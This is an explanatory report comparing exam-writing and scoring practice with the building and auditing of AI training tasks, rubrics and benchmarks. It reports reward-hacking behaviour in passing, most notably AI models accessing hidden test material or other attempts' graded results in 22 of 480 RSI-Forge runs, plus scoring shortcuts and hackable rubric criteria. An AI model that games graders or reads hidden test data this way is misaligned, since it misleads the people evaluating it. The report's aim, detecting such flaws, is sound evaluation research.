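| One option fully answers the question and the other three are false | Have exactly one best answer |
| Options match in form, detail and completeness | Options should be the same kind of thing |
| Distractors are false in this case but plausible in another | Distractors should come from typical errors |
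| No "all of the above" or "none of the above" | The same, with mixed evidence |
| No clues from length, wording or position | The same |
| Questions on the same case don't overlap | The blueprint controls how often a test covers a point |

The main differences are in the answer options. MetaRubric uses three distractors, while most research on exams finds that two are enough. Its distractors also don't need to reveal what a student has misunderstood, since the quiz only tests whether a fact is present.

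The similarity probably has little to do with the testing literature. The papers on MetaRubric, QUBRIC, ARISE-RL and RSI-Forge cite no work on educational testing. The developers, or the language models they used, may have picked up the rules from general advice.

A second call to a language model reviews each quiz question. It receives the source, the target fact and the options, but not the author's answer, and has to identify the correct option itself. This is a useful safeguard because a reviewer who knows the author's answer can easily interpret the question to fit it.

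The small reader then tries the question without the policy's answer, and the question passes only if the reader chooses a wrong option. A question that the reader can answer this way is flawed, like a reading-comprehension question that examinees can answer without the passage. Fan and Yoon used this screen for the training questions but exempted some of their evaluation questions, including the set for HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark. In two sets about dental X-rays, they kept every question once the reader had answered more than 90 per cent of them incorrectly.

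The screen can accept a question because its listed answer is wrong, a weakness that a test developer would recognise. A reader guessing at random would be wrong about 75 per cent of the time, so an error rate above 90 per cent means that something in the questions leads the reader away from the listed answers. Tempting distractors are the likely reason, since the question writer can revise a question and its distractors when the reader succeeds, but wrong answer keys would have the same effect. If the key to the shirt question wrongly gave £48 and the reader chose £50, the screen would count this as the reader's error and accept the question. The instructions forbid adding errors or ambiguity to make the reader fail, but the review call still has to catch any wrong key.

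### Review by experts and by models

RSI-Forge divides the work among three AI agents, all running Claude Opus 5 in separate sessions. An author builds the environment, a reviewer checks that the instructions are clear and that the scoring measures the stated objective, and a reproducer tries the paper's method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate sessions don't make the agents' errors independent. A misconception shared by the author and reviewer will go unnoticed.

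They then asked human experts with doctorates in the relevant fields to rate 90 of the 180 environments and give a written reason for every rating. Three AI agents, each running a different model, rated the same environments on the same nine-part scale, which describes what a score of 1, 3 or 5 means. The table paraphrases the descriptions for 1 and 5 and gives the average ratings.

| Quality | Score of 1 | Score of 5 | Experts | AI judges |
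|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | A toy with no research content | A problem the reviewer would gladly give a student | 4.39 | 4.59 |
| Headroom | The starting program is near the best possible score | Large room for improvement from a source the reviewer can name | 4.81 | 4.89 |
| Resistance to saturation | One change achieves most of the gain | Improvement requires several independent ideas | 3.09 | 3.98 |
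| Faithfulness | Unrelated to the paper | The paper's problem, honestly posed | 3.72 | 4.22 |
| Metric validity | Measures something else | The quantity the field would report | 4.40 | 4.49 |
| Single objective | Trades two objectives without saying so | One quantity, with a constraint that matters | 4.61 | 4.66 |
| Shortcut resistance | The reviewer can name a trick that scores | The scoring blocks the tricks the reviewer tried | 4.09 | 4.67 |
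| Discrimination | Scores look noisy | The possible gain is larger than the noise | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| Separate test conditions | The test cases are a random sample of the practice cases | The test cases differ in a way that matters | 4.33 | 4.67 |

Several of these qualities correspond to questions test developers ask. Headroom resembles difficulty, and a low rating for metric validity would mean that the score reflects something outside the construct. The AI judges rated environments much more favourably than the experts did on saturation, shortcuts and faithfulness. For example, one environment was based on a paper about recognising what people were seeing from recordings of their brain activity, but it replaced the real recordings with simple artificial data. The expert gave it 2 for faithfulness, while the AI judges averaged 4.5.

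Part of the gap arose because the experts received summaries of how AI models had performed in the environments and the AI judges did not. One expert gave an environment the lowest rating for saturation partly because models had reached the target score in their first session, and partly because a method supplied with the task achieved about 69 per cent of the possible gain in five minutes of computing. Like the USMLE's pass-mark panels, these experts could take performance data into account.

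Only one expert rated each environment, so a low rating could reflect a strict expert or a poor environment. The experts rated the environments after Wang and colleagues had accepted them, and acceptance never depended on the ratings. At NBME, by contrast, a committee could delete an item before any examinee saw it.

### Reference solutions and trial runs

An exam writer checks an answer key by thinking the question through again, while a task writer can often run the reference solution and see whether the verifier accepts it. Wang and colleagues mention that Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, includes solutions written by people, along with tests to verify the results. A working reference solution shows that the task is possible and that the verifier accepts at least one correct attempt.

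In RSI-Forge, the reproducer provides a stricter check by implementing the paper's method independently. It receives the paper and everything a model attempting the task would see, but not the author's solution, the test data or the target score. If its version doesn't beat the starting program on the test data, the environment fails. Other checks test whether differences in score are larger than the variation between repeated evaluations.

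Each environment has its own metric, so RSI-Forge converts scores to a common scale. If w is the starting program's score and u is the target, a score of v becomes

b = (v − w) / (u − w).

In one environment, the model has to estimate the state of the weather from partial, noisy observations. The starting program has an average error of 1.786, the target is 1.156, and the reproduced method reaches 1.390, so its score is (1.390 − 1.786) / (1.156 − 1.786), or about 0.63. This confirms that the task is solvable and leaves room for a better solution, but not that the verifier accepts every valid approach. A test like the one for the empty date would have passed this check, because the writer's own repair worked.

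ARISE-RL obtains something like pretest data from the model in training. The model attempts each new question eight times. If K is the number of attempts and c the number of successes, the Generator earns a difficulty bonus of

2 × max(0, 1 − |c − K/2| / (K/2)).

Four successes in eight attempts earn the full bonus of 2, two or six earn 1, and none or eight earn nothing. An attempt counts as a success if its reward is at least 0.9. The reward is 0.8 times the share of criteria met, plus 0.2 if the attempt meets them all, so an attempt that misses any criterion scores below 0.8 and does not count as a success.

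Eight attempts is a very small sample. If the model's true success rate on a question is 50 per cent, it will still succeed two or fewer times, or six or more, in about 29 per cent of such samples. More attempts would not solve the problem of ambiguous criteria. Suppose a question is easy except for one ambiguous criterion, which the judge accepts at random half the time. The model will succeed in about half its attempts, and the Generator will earn nearly the same bonus as for a well-made question of medium difficulty.

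QUBRIC keeps only tasks on which the model's pass rate before training is 20 to 50 per cent. It also compares individual criteria, and Zhang and colleagues call a criterion discriminative if some sample answers pass it and others fail. For example, one user had asked how much testosterone is safe for men. A model that rewrote this question without key points asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and all four sample answers failed all six criteria. The version rewritten with key points described an Olympic powerlifter with a high reading, and 10 of its 13 criteria were discriminative across the four answers.

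That is a much weaker requirement than discrimination in a test. A judge who tossed a coin for each of four answers would give at least one pass and one failure 7 times out of 8, which is more often than 10 in 13. The comparison does show that the first set of criteria was useless for training, because every answer received the same score. To show that the second set was good, the researchers would need to check whether answers that pass one criterion also tend to do well on the others.

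### Revision and retirement

Most environments in RSI-Forge failed at least one check before passing. Of the 180 accepted, 79 per cent needed repair, and the author agent had up to three attempts at each stage. Wang and colleagues used a model to classify the defects in the repair records, and some records contained several:

- In 66 per cent, a check could not detect the failure it was meant to catch.
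- In 63 per cent, the instructions were wrong or incomplete.
- In 54 per cent, a check inspected a different copy of the code from the one it was supposed to inspect.
- In 37 per cent, a solution could gain points without doing the intended work.

Three of these four concern the scoring or the checks on it, which suggests that reviewing only the prompt would miss most defects. The list includes only the defects that the checks found. Four AI models later attempted 120 of the environments, and the records showed access to hidden test material or another attempt's graded results in 22 of 480 series of attempts. The final checks had confirmed that each environment would start, accept a solution and grade it, but not that all the grading material was inaccessible to the models.

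In MetaRubric, revision continues during training. Between stages, a language model may rewrite one criterion that proved unclear when applied to recent answers. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a general remark about regional differences no longer earns the mark. The new wording is accepted only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on 20 other cases by more than 0.02 and a separate review confirms that the requirement is the same. By the end of training with a small model, this process had revised 45 per cent of the 10,448 physician-written criteria from HealthBench, the parent set of HealthBench-Hard.

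In the published settings, GPT-5.4-mini judges the answers during training, proposes the revisions, reviews them and supplies the reference judgements. The revisions can therefore make criteria clearer to GPT-5.4-mini, but no step checks whether a physician would still agree with the result. In the USMLE programme, by contrast, the writers and committee checked an editor's changes.

Papers on training pipelines rarely describe how tasks are retired. ARISE-RL replaces its training questions on a schedule. Its Generator writes a new set every 120 training steps, and 500 are kept after duplicates are removed. QUBRIC's tasks and criteria stay the same throughout training. Neither system retires a task because the facts in its criteria are no longer correct. Outdated facts matter little in a short research run, but a developer may keep a useful set of tasks for years. Some of ARISE-RL's criteria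 depend on recent web search results, and those would need the same periodic review as a medical answer key.

### Stages that are often missing

The table compares how the USMLE programme and three AI systems handle each stage. The AI columns describe the training tasks or environments, not the benchmarks that some of the same groups wrote with more human help.

| Stage | USMLE (2009) | ARISE-RL | QUBRIC | RSI-Forge |
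|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Blueprint | Separate instructions for each type of task | Topics that users raised | 18 research fields |
| Author | Trained doctors | A model | A model | A model |
| Review | Editor and committee | Automatic checks on tool use and format | Four checks by a model | A model, then experts for half of the accepted environments |
| Trial | At least 200 examinees | Eight attempts by the model in training | Attempts by the model before training | Independent reproduction |
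| Revision | Another pretest after any change | The Generator learns to write better tasks | Discards tasks that fail | Up to three repairs at each stage |
| Retirement | Review every three years | New questions every 120 steps | None during training | None described |

Fairness review is the clearest omission. None of the nine qualities in RSI-Forge's scale, QUBRIC's four rules for criteria or MetaRubric's instructions for quiz questions covers it. The omission may be harmless for a task about weather data, but a criterion for medical advice can have the same bias as the criterion about the tenant's deposit.

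The systems also make little use of item statistics. Developers collect many attempts at each task, so they could calculate each criterion's discrimination. QUBRIC comes closest by counting the criteria that produce both passes and failures.

A simpler missing step is to have two experts mark the same answers separately and compare their decisions. Disagreement would reveal an ambiguous criterion before training begins. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba had three annotators independently score 50 answers for each ARISE-RL benchmark. The AI judge agreed with the majority 82.3 per cent of the time on research reports and 77.9 per cent on travel plans. But the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with one another, so readers can't tell whether the judge or unclear criteria caused its disagreements with the majority. At Amazon, the annotators who checked 100 of QUBRIC's judgements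 could see the models' verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with the models.

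## Audits of AI question sets with test-development methods

Benchmarks are easier to audit than training tasks because their questions are usually public and dozens of models have already answered them. Researchers have checked benchmarks against item-writing rules and calculated item statistics from AI models' answers. The faults they found, such as wrong answer keys and graders that reject correct answers, can also spoil a training task.

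### Checking benchmarks against the writing rules

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit that uses language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions. They first surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23 per cent reported no quality control.

The toolkit checks for contamination by searching the web for each question and its answer. GPT-5 then judges whether any result contains the same question, exactly or almost exactly. A page that only states the relevant fact doesn't count. If the question is online, a model may have been trained on it, much as a student may have seen a leaked exam.

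The toolkit also checks for shortcuts, which are clues in the options that let a model answer without reading the question. Three models see only the options, choose one, and then guess the question. If the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, one model may pick the can because it is the only drink. Another may notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the can. Only the first model has used a shortcut, so the toolkit flags a question when most of the models choose correctly but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. Models could answer 83 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, from the options alone, but the toolkit found shortcuts in only 6 per cent.

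To find writing errors, the toolkit applies the 19 rules on Tarrant and colleagues' list. A model checks each question against one rule at a time, with a definition and six examples for each rule.

### Modest agreement with people

Balepur and colleagues checked 23 models and several search tools against 8,042 human judgements. Of these, 3,919 were new judgements of benchmark questions: 229 on contamination, 271 on shortcuts and 3,419 on writing errors. The other 4,123 were existing judgements of writing errors in exam questions for students. Computer science graduate students made the new judgements. A second annotator repeated a sample and agreed at least 84 per cent of the time.

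The table shows the best general-purpose model's results on each type of flaw. The fourth column shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the more common answer.

| Flaw | Model | Accuracy | Always giving the more common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 54% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors, benchmark questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
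| Writing errors, student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

On the student exams, a program that never reported a flaw would have been right more often than Gemini. The older toolkit SAQUET did better on those exams, with a kappa of 0.48, but its developers had tuned it on them, and its kappa was only 0.28 on the benchmark questions. The contamination check was right 86 per cent of the time when it flagged a question, but it seems to have missed more than two in five of the contaminated questions.

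The figures for writing errors may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. Balepur and colleagues included many questions that GPT-5 had already flagged, so that rare flaws would appear in the sample. In a set with fewer flaws, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. For the audit, they also chose the best model for each rule using the same judgements they used to measure its agreement.

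### What the audit found

The audit covered up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. Overall, 83 per cent of the questions broke at least two writing rules, enough for Balepur and colleagues to consider a question unacceptable by educational standards. The rate ranged from 25 per cent for a set of SAT mathematics questions to 100 per cent for HellaSwag, in which models choose the most sensible ending for a passage. Seven sets had rates of at least 90 per cent.

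A rule that nearly every question breaks can't help a reviewer decide which questions to read first. Some rules also fit these benchmarks badly. For example, HellaSwag questions are passages for models to complete, so they break the rule against incomplete stems by design.

Questions from student exams had fewer writing errors than most questions written by crowdworkers or generated by software, but they were more often available online. The toolkit found 45 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, on the web. Many exam questions appear on flashcard and tutoring sites.

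Ten models then answered all the questions. Their average accuracy was 75 per cent on questions with two or more writing errors and 83 per cent on the rest. The table shows this gap for five benchmarks with a reasonable number of questions in both groups.

| Benchmark | Questions with two or more errors | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | 25% | 74% | 79% |
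| ARC (school science) | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 68% | 81% |
| MMLU | 64% | 77% | 83% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 77% | 45% | 57% |

The gap was even wider in TruthfulQA, at 77 against 93 per cent, but only about a dozen of its questions had fewer than two errors.

As in Downing's study of medical exams, the flawed and unflawed questions are different questions, so the flawed ones may be harder for reasons other than their errors. AQuA and SuperGPQA often list numerical options out of order. That breaks a rule but is unlikely to confuse a language model, so the 13-point gap in AQuA probably has other causes as well. The flags also come from language models, which may be more likely to call a question unclear when they find it difficult.

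Contamination and shortcuts had less effect. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy was 78 per cent on contaminated questions and 76 per cent on uncontaminated ones, although the gap in MMLU was ten points. Across all questions, accuracy was 77 per cent both with and without shortcuts.

Balepur and colleagues also ranked the ten models before and after removing flawed questions. Removing contaminated questions or those with shortcuts changed no model's rank. Removing questions with two or more writing errors moved six models by one or two places:

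| Model | Rank on all questions | Rank without flawed questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 6 | 5 |

The other four kept their places. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the ranks less, and the difference was statistically significant. Some of the rank changes reflect tiny score differences, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 0.3 percentage points on the remaining questions.

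### Repairs that add new errors

Other researchers had already published improved versions of some of these benchmarks, so Balepur and colleagues ran the toolkit on those too. To make MMLU harder, MMLU-Pro adds distractors written by a language model. Average accuracy fell from 79 to 63 per cent, but the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7 to 17 per cent, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10 to 22 per cent. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change", so a model that chooses the distractor is marked wrong for a correct answer.

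GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, has a similar trade-off. The share of questions with more than one correct answer fell from 18 to 4 per cent, but the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68 to 79 per cent.

Balepur and colleagues then asked three language models to repair TruthfulQA questions, giving them a list of the errors the toolkit had found. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent. However, 56 to 68 per cent of the repaired questions had a new error, and at most 32 per cent were free of errors. So the USMLE programme's rule that every changed item needs another pretest seems sensible for repairs by software too.

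### Models as examinees

Item statistics can be calculated from a record of who answered each question correctly, without judging whether the question is well written. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each model's result on every question, because a total score hides faulty questions. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

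The researchers used it to calculate difficulty and item-rest correlations for 567 MMLU questions and 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The examinees were 66 models from before November 2023 for MMLU and 72 models from after June 2024 for MMLU-Pro. The researchers then grouped the questions by difficulty and compared average discrimination within each group.

| Models answering correctly | MMLU questions | Average discrimination | MMLU-Pro questions | Average discrimination |
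|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The table leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro questions on which every model got the same result, because discrimination can't be calculated for them.

Fewer than 20 per cent of the models correctly answered each of the 144 hardest MMLU questions, although blind guessing among the four options would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Strong models did no better on these questions than weak ones. A wrong answer key would produce this pattern, but so would a sound question with a tempting wrong option that was too hard for all the models of 2023.

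Average discrimination, weighted by the number of questions, is about 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. More than half of this gap arises because the MMLU-Pro questions were easier for the newer models, and very hard questions discriminated badly in both sets. With MMLU's mix of difficulties, MMLU-Pro would average about 0.33.

The researchers also grouped questions by which models tended to get them right, using a method called item factor analysis. They applied it to a set of simple deduction problems called bAbI Task 15. A typical problem states facts, such as that sheep fear mice and that Jessica is a sheep, and then asks what one of the characters fears. The problems fell into three groups that almost exactly matched the answers: one for "sheep", one for "wolf", and one for "mouse" and "cat". The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, not only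 on deduction. Someone reading the problems one at a time would be unlikely to notice this.

### Using correlations to find invalid questions

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use correlations between questions to decide which ones experts should reread. Benchmark results are commonly summarised by a model's average score, which captures everything the benchmark measures about the model only if all the questions depend on a single ability. A model with more of that ability would have a better chance on every question, so models that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer any other correctly. A question that correlates weakly or negatively with the others is either faulty or measures something else.

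For each pair of questions, they calculate a tetrachoric correlation, which rests on the same assumption as the biserial. They average each question's correlations and send the questions with the lowest averages to experts. They applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models for each, and experts checked the 50 lowest-ranked questions in each benchmark. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment.

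In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 questions had a real flaw, and the rate was lower in the others. Judging these results also requires knowing how many flawed questions the experts would have found in a random 50. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this can be roughly estimated. Truong and colleagues found about 30 of its first 100 questions invalid, so 50 random questions would contain about 15.

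Nearly all of those 30 had sound wording and a correct key, and the fault lay in the grading program. In one example, it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". It also took the last number in the answer as the model's result, even when the model had given its result and then repeated a figure from the question. A reviewer who reads only questions and keys would miss these faults, which in a training task would be faults in the verifier.

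Some other flaws were even harder to see from the text. One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype. It uses Australian-sounding slang to request a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, who works in technology. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and received better safety scores. In a Thai exam, software that converted a scanned page into text had changed an option from seven to three, which left the question with no correct answer.

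The method also gives some support to the old item-writing rule against offering "all of the above" as an answer. In five MMLU subjects, many models preferred that option whenever it was available. Because it was usually correct, they did unusually well on questions that should have been hard.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a sound question can have a negative correlation if it requires a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. The method also misses some faulty questions. The researchers tested three related statistics on GSM8K, where earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Each statistic ranked many of the 88 near the top, but none found them all, and the three flagged different questions. The new review also found 16 invalid questions that those annotators had missed.

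### Rechecking the problems that models fail

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real programming faults from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the program's code, and hidden automated tests check whether its repair works. Some tests check that the repair fixes the fault, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes two rounds of expert review. In 2024, software engineers examined 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to each, and kept the 500 they considered sound, which became SWE-bench Verified. For the later audit, OpenAI ran its model o3 on these 500 problems 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82, had tests that reject working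 repairs. Useful Machines, a blog that summarises the audit, describes the 59.4 per cent more broadly, as problems with faults in either the tests or the description.

Three engineers had approved each of those problems two years earlier. Like the trained writers whose USMLE items failed the pretest, they could not find all the faults by reading. OpenAI used the model's results to choose which problems to review again, and the engineers identified the faults. Their judgement was necessary because about 56 of the 138 problems may have been difficult rather than faulty.

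Auditing only the problems that models fail misses some faulty tests. It can catch a test that rejects a good repair, like the one that called a function directly with an empty date, because such a test makes the problem look hard. But it leaves out problems that look easy because their tests accept bad repairs. Contamination can also hide a faulty test. OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of the original programmers' repairs, which suggests that the models had seen those repairs in training. A model that remembers the original repair will pass a test that accepts nothing else. To find these faults, an auditor has to examine a sample of the problems that models solve.

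The 82 problems make up 16 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 are faulty. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found serious faults in about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

### Where rules and statistics disagree

Balepur and colleagues fitted item response theory curves to their ten models' answers and concluded that questions with writing errors have higher discrimination. If so, a developer who skipped the writing rules and relied on item statistics would favour the badly written questions.

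But their own figures show the opposite. Average discrimination was 1.27 for questions with two or more writing errors and 1.33 for the rest, and was lower for the flawed questions in 10 of the 11 benchmarks that allow a comparison. They may have misread the sign of a percentage. Their table gives the change from flawed to unflawed questions, so a positive number means the unflawed questions discriminate better.

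The corrected result agrees with the exam studies, in which flawed questions discriminated slightly less well than sound ones. But a gap of 0.06 is far too small to identify individual bad questions, so a developer who keeps every question with acceptable discrimination will still keep most of the badly written ones.

The two audits of MMLU-Pro also point in different directions. By the writing rules, it has more faulty distractors than MMLU. In OpenEval, it has a smaller proportion of weakly discriminating questions. Several differences between the audits could explain this:

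- The models were different. The 72 models that answered MMLU-Pro were newer than the 66 that answered MMLU, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* names this as a possible confounding factor.
- MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options instead of four, so fewer weak models succeed by guessing. Lucky guesses weaken the relation between a question and the rest of the test.
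- An implausible distractor that no model chooses has no effect on discrimination, although it breaks a rule.
- MMLU-Pro's developers also removed poor questions, which may have done more good than the new distractors did harm.
- The toolkit may have flagged some distractors that are actually fine. Earlier software was particularly poor at detecting questions with more than one correct answer.

A better comparison would give the same models both versions of the same questions. Researchers could also check whether the MMLU-Pro questions with two correct answers are the ones that discriminate badly. If they are, the rule identifies a real problem that doesn't show up in the averages.

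### Too few models, too much alike

An item statistic is nearly useless with few examinees. Suppose a developer runs seven models on a set of tasks and finds that one task has an item-rest correlation of 0.40, which would be a good result in an exam. The method used earlier for 200 examinees gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the task might separate strong models from weak ones very well, or weak models might do better on it than strong ones.

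| Independent models | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.51 to 0.89 |
| 10 | −0.31 to 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 70 | 0.18 to 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.28 to 0.51 |

The method is only a rough guide for the smallest samples. It takes about 25 models just to rule out a correlation of zero. With ten models, the BenchMarker audit could show an average difference over thousands of questions, but not whether a particular question discriminates.

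The intervals also assume that the models are independent examinees, and they usually aren't. Developers release models in families, train them on much of the same text, and sometimes build one model from another. Seventy models therefore provide less information than seventy unrelated people would. Suppose they come from ten developers with seven models each, and the results of two models from the same developer correlate at 0.5. For estimating an item's difficulty, the effective number of examinees is

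70 / (1 + (7 − 1) × 0.5) = 17.5.

If the same reduction applied to discrimination, the interval around 0.40 would include zero again. The correlation of 0.5 is hypothetical, and nobody knows the right figure for a particular group of models. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues gave one model four different roles on reading questions and got almost no useful information about discrimination.

Truong and colleagues found that, on GSM8K, the share of flagged questions that were really invalid rose with the number of models and with the number of developers. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and updating the selection every quarter. A laboratory with only its own models can't meet this standard, and running dozens of outside models on long programming tasks would be expensive.

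The OpenEval researchers tested how stable their figures were by expanding the MMLU-Pro sample to 122 models, 85 of them from five developers. Leaving out each developer in turn hardly changed the ranking of questions by discrimination, so no single company's models determined the results. The models may still not be independent, because models from different companies may share training text and mistakes.

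Shared training text can even make a faulty question look good. Suppose a question has a wrong key and the benchmark's answers are online. If the models that remember the most text are also the strongest overall, they will give the listed answer more often than weaker models do, and the question will have a positive discrimination. In the shirt example, the strongest examinees exposed the wrong key by choosing £50, but models that had memorised the answer sheet would choose £48.

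## Experiments that plant defects in rubrics

Many training tasks have no single right answer, so the reward depends on a rubric, which can be wrong just as an answer key can. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that a poor rubric written by a language model can do more harm than having no rubric. Researchers have begun to plant defects in sound rubrics to find out which checks catch them. Many of their measures come from educational testing, where people have scored essays and other open-ended answers for decades.

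### How testing programmes score open answers

Test developers usually call a rubric a scoring guide. A holistic guide gives one score for the whole answer, and an analytic guide gives a separate score for each quality. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education uses an analytic guide for school essays. In grades 3 to 5, a pupil earns up to four points for developing ideas and up to three for standard English. A pupil who argues well but writes ungrammatically might get 4 and 1. With a holistic guide, each scorer would have to decide how much the grammar matters.

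The wording of a scoring guide affects how well scorers agree. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a guide that gave the top score for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with details that "clearly support the argument". The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement by up to 30 per cent. But the revised wording no longer mentions thoroughness, so the developer must check that the guide still measures the intended skill.

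Even a clear scoring guide needs sample answers to show what each score looks like. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) recommends samples that cover every score level and the different styles and approaches that can earn it. Some should be unusual answers that scorers will find difficult. Several experts must agree on each sample's score, because scorers will copy any mistake in that score.

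NAEP, the American school survey, collects 200 sample responses per item, some to train scorers and others to test them, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the survey. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* describes two sets of 10 to 12 papers that experts have already scored. To qualify, a scorer must match the experts' scores exactly on 90 per cent of the papers for a two-point item, 80 per cent for a three-point item and 70 per cent for longer scales. Two sets are still a small sample, so a scorer who would agree with the experts 80 per cent of the time in the long run has about a one in five chance of reaching 90 per cent on 20 papers.

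Checks continue after scoring begins. ETS recommends mixing answers with agreed scores into each scorer's normal work, and in one of its programmes about one answer in twenty had an agreed score. Supervisors also rescore some of the answers each scorer has marked. In NAEP, a second scorer marks 25 per cent of the responses, according to NCES. NAEP also gives current scorers a set of answers from an earlier survey to check whether the standard has shifted since then. Answers with agreed scores can reveal a mistake that two scorers both make, which double scoring can't.

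The percentage of agreement depends partly on the length of the scale. Two people who choose between two scores at random will agree half the time, and with five scores they will agree a fifth of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two scorers agree on 80 per cent of answers, kappa is 0.60 when chance agreement is 50 per cent and 0.75 when it is 20 per cent.

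### Treating a criterion as an item

A criterion in an AI rubric works much like a test item, so a developer can check each criterion individually, starting with whether it belongs in the rubric.

In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple measure for test items, the content validity ratio (CVR). A panel of experts decides whether each item is essential. If n of the N experts say that it is, the ratio is

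CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

When four of five experts call a criterion essential, its CVR is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. The ratio is 1 when all five call it essential, 0.2 when three do, and −1 when none do. A panel of five gives only weak evidence, because at least four would call a criterion essential 19 per cent of the time if each expert decided by tossing a coin.

CVR takes no account of how many points a criterion is worth. Suppose the rubric for a letter explaining a diagnosis has three criteria:

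- names the diagnosis in plain words (50 points)
- describes the treatment (30 points)
- says when to seek urgent help (20 points)

The developer can calculate the share of the score that a letter keeps after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others:

share kept = 1 − (points for the failed criterion / total points).

A letter that leaves out the advice about urgent help scores 1 − 20/100, or 0.8. If doctors consider that advice essential, 0.8 is far too high. The score also depends on how many criteria the rubric has. With 15 equally weighted criteria, a letter that fails only one scores 0.93. Some rubrics solve this with a gate, a rule that gives zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion.

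### Nine ways to spoil a rubric

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used these measures in an experiment at Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They first compiled a list of common defects. Three experts wrote criticisms of rubrics from five collections, and GPT-5.2 sorted the criticisms into proposed categories. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics, until they found no new problems in new rubrics.

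An earlier version of the list had eight categories. Three annotators applied it independently and agreed with an average kappa of 0.64. They found subjective language in 87 per cent of software-generated rubrics and 53 per cent of human-written ones. The human-written rubrics more often graded the wrong thing or were too strict (63 per cent, against 20 per cent of the generated ones). These percentages are rough, because they appear to come from only 30 generated and 19 human-written rubrics.

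The current version has nine categories. The table illustrates them with the rubric for the letter, and its last column gives the clearest effect of each defect in the experiment.

| Defect | Example | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Gives suitable advice" | Slightly lower relevance ratings |
| Ungrounded verification | "States the correct dose", without giving the dose | Slightly lower relevance ratings |
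| Non-atomic | "Names the diagnosis and says when to seek urgent help" | Fewer criteria, with higher weighted relevance |
| Missing criteria | No criterion about urgent help | Fewer criteria |
| Rigid | "Names the diagnosis in a sentence of exactly ten words" | Lower average CVR |
| Redundant criteria | Two criteria that both check for advice on urgent help | More criteria |
| Hackability | "Contains the word 'urgent'" | Much lower average CVR |
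| Misaligned | "Describes the history of the disease" | Lower average CVR |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for urgent help and 50 for layout | Weights no longer follow the panel's ratings |

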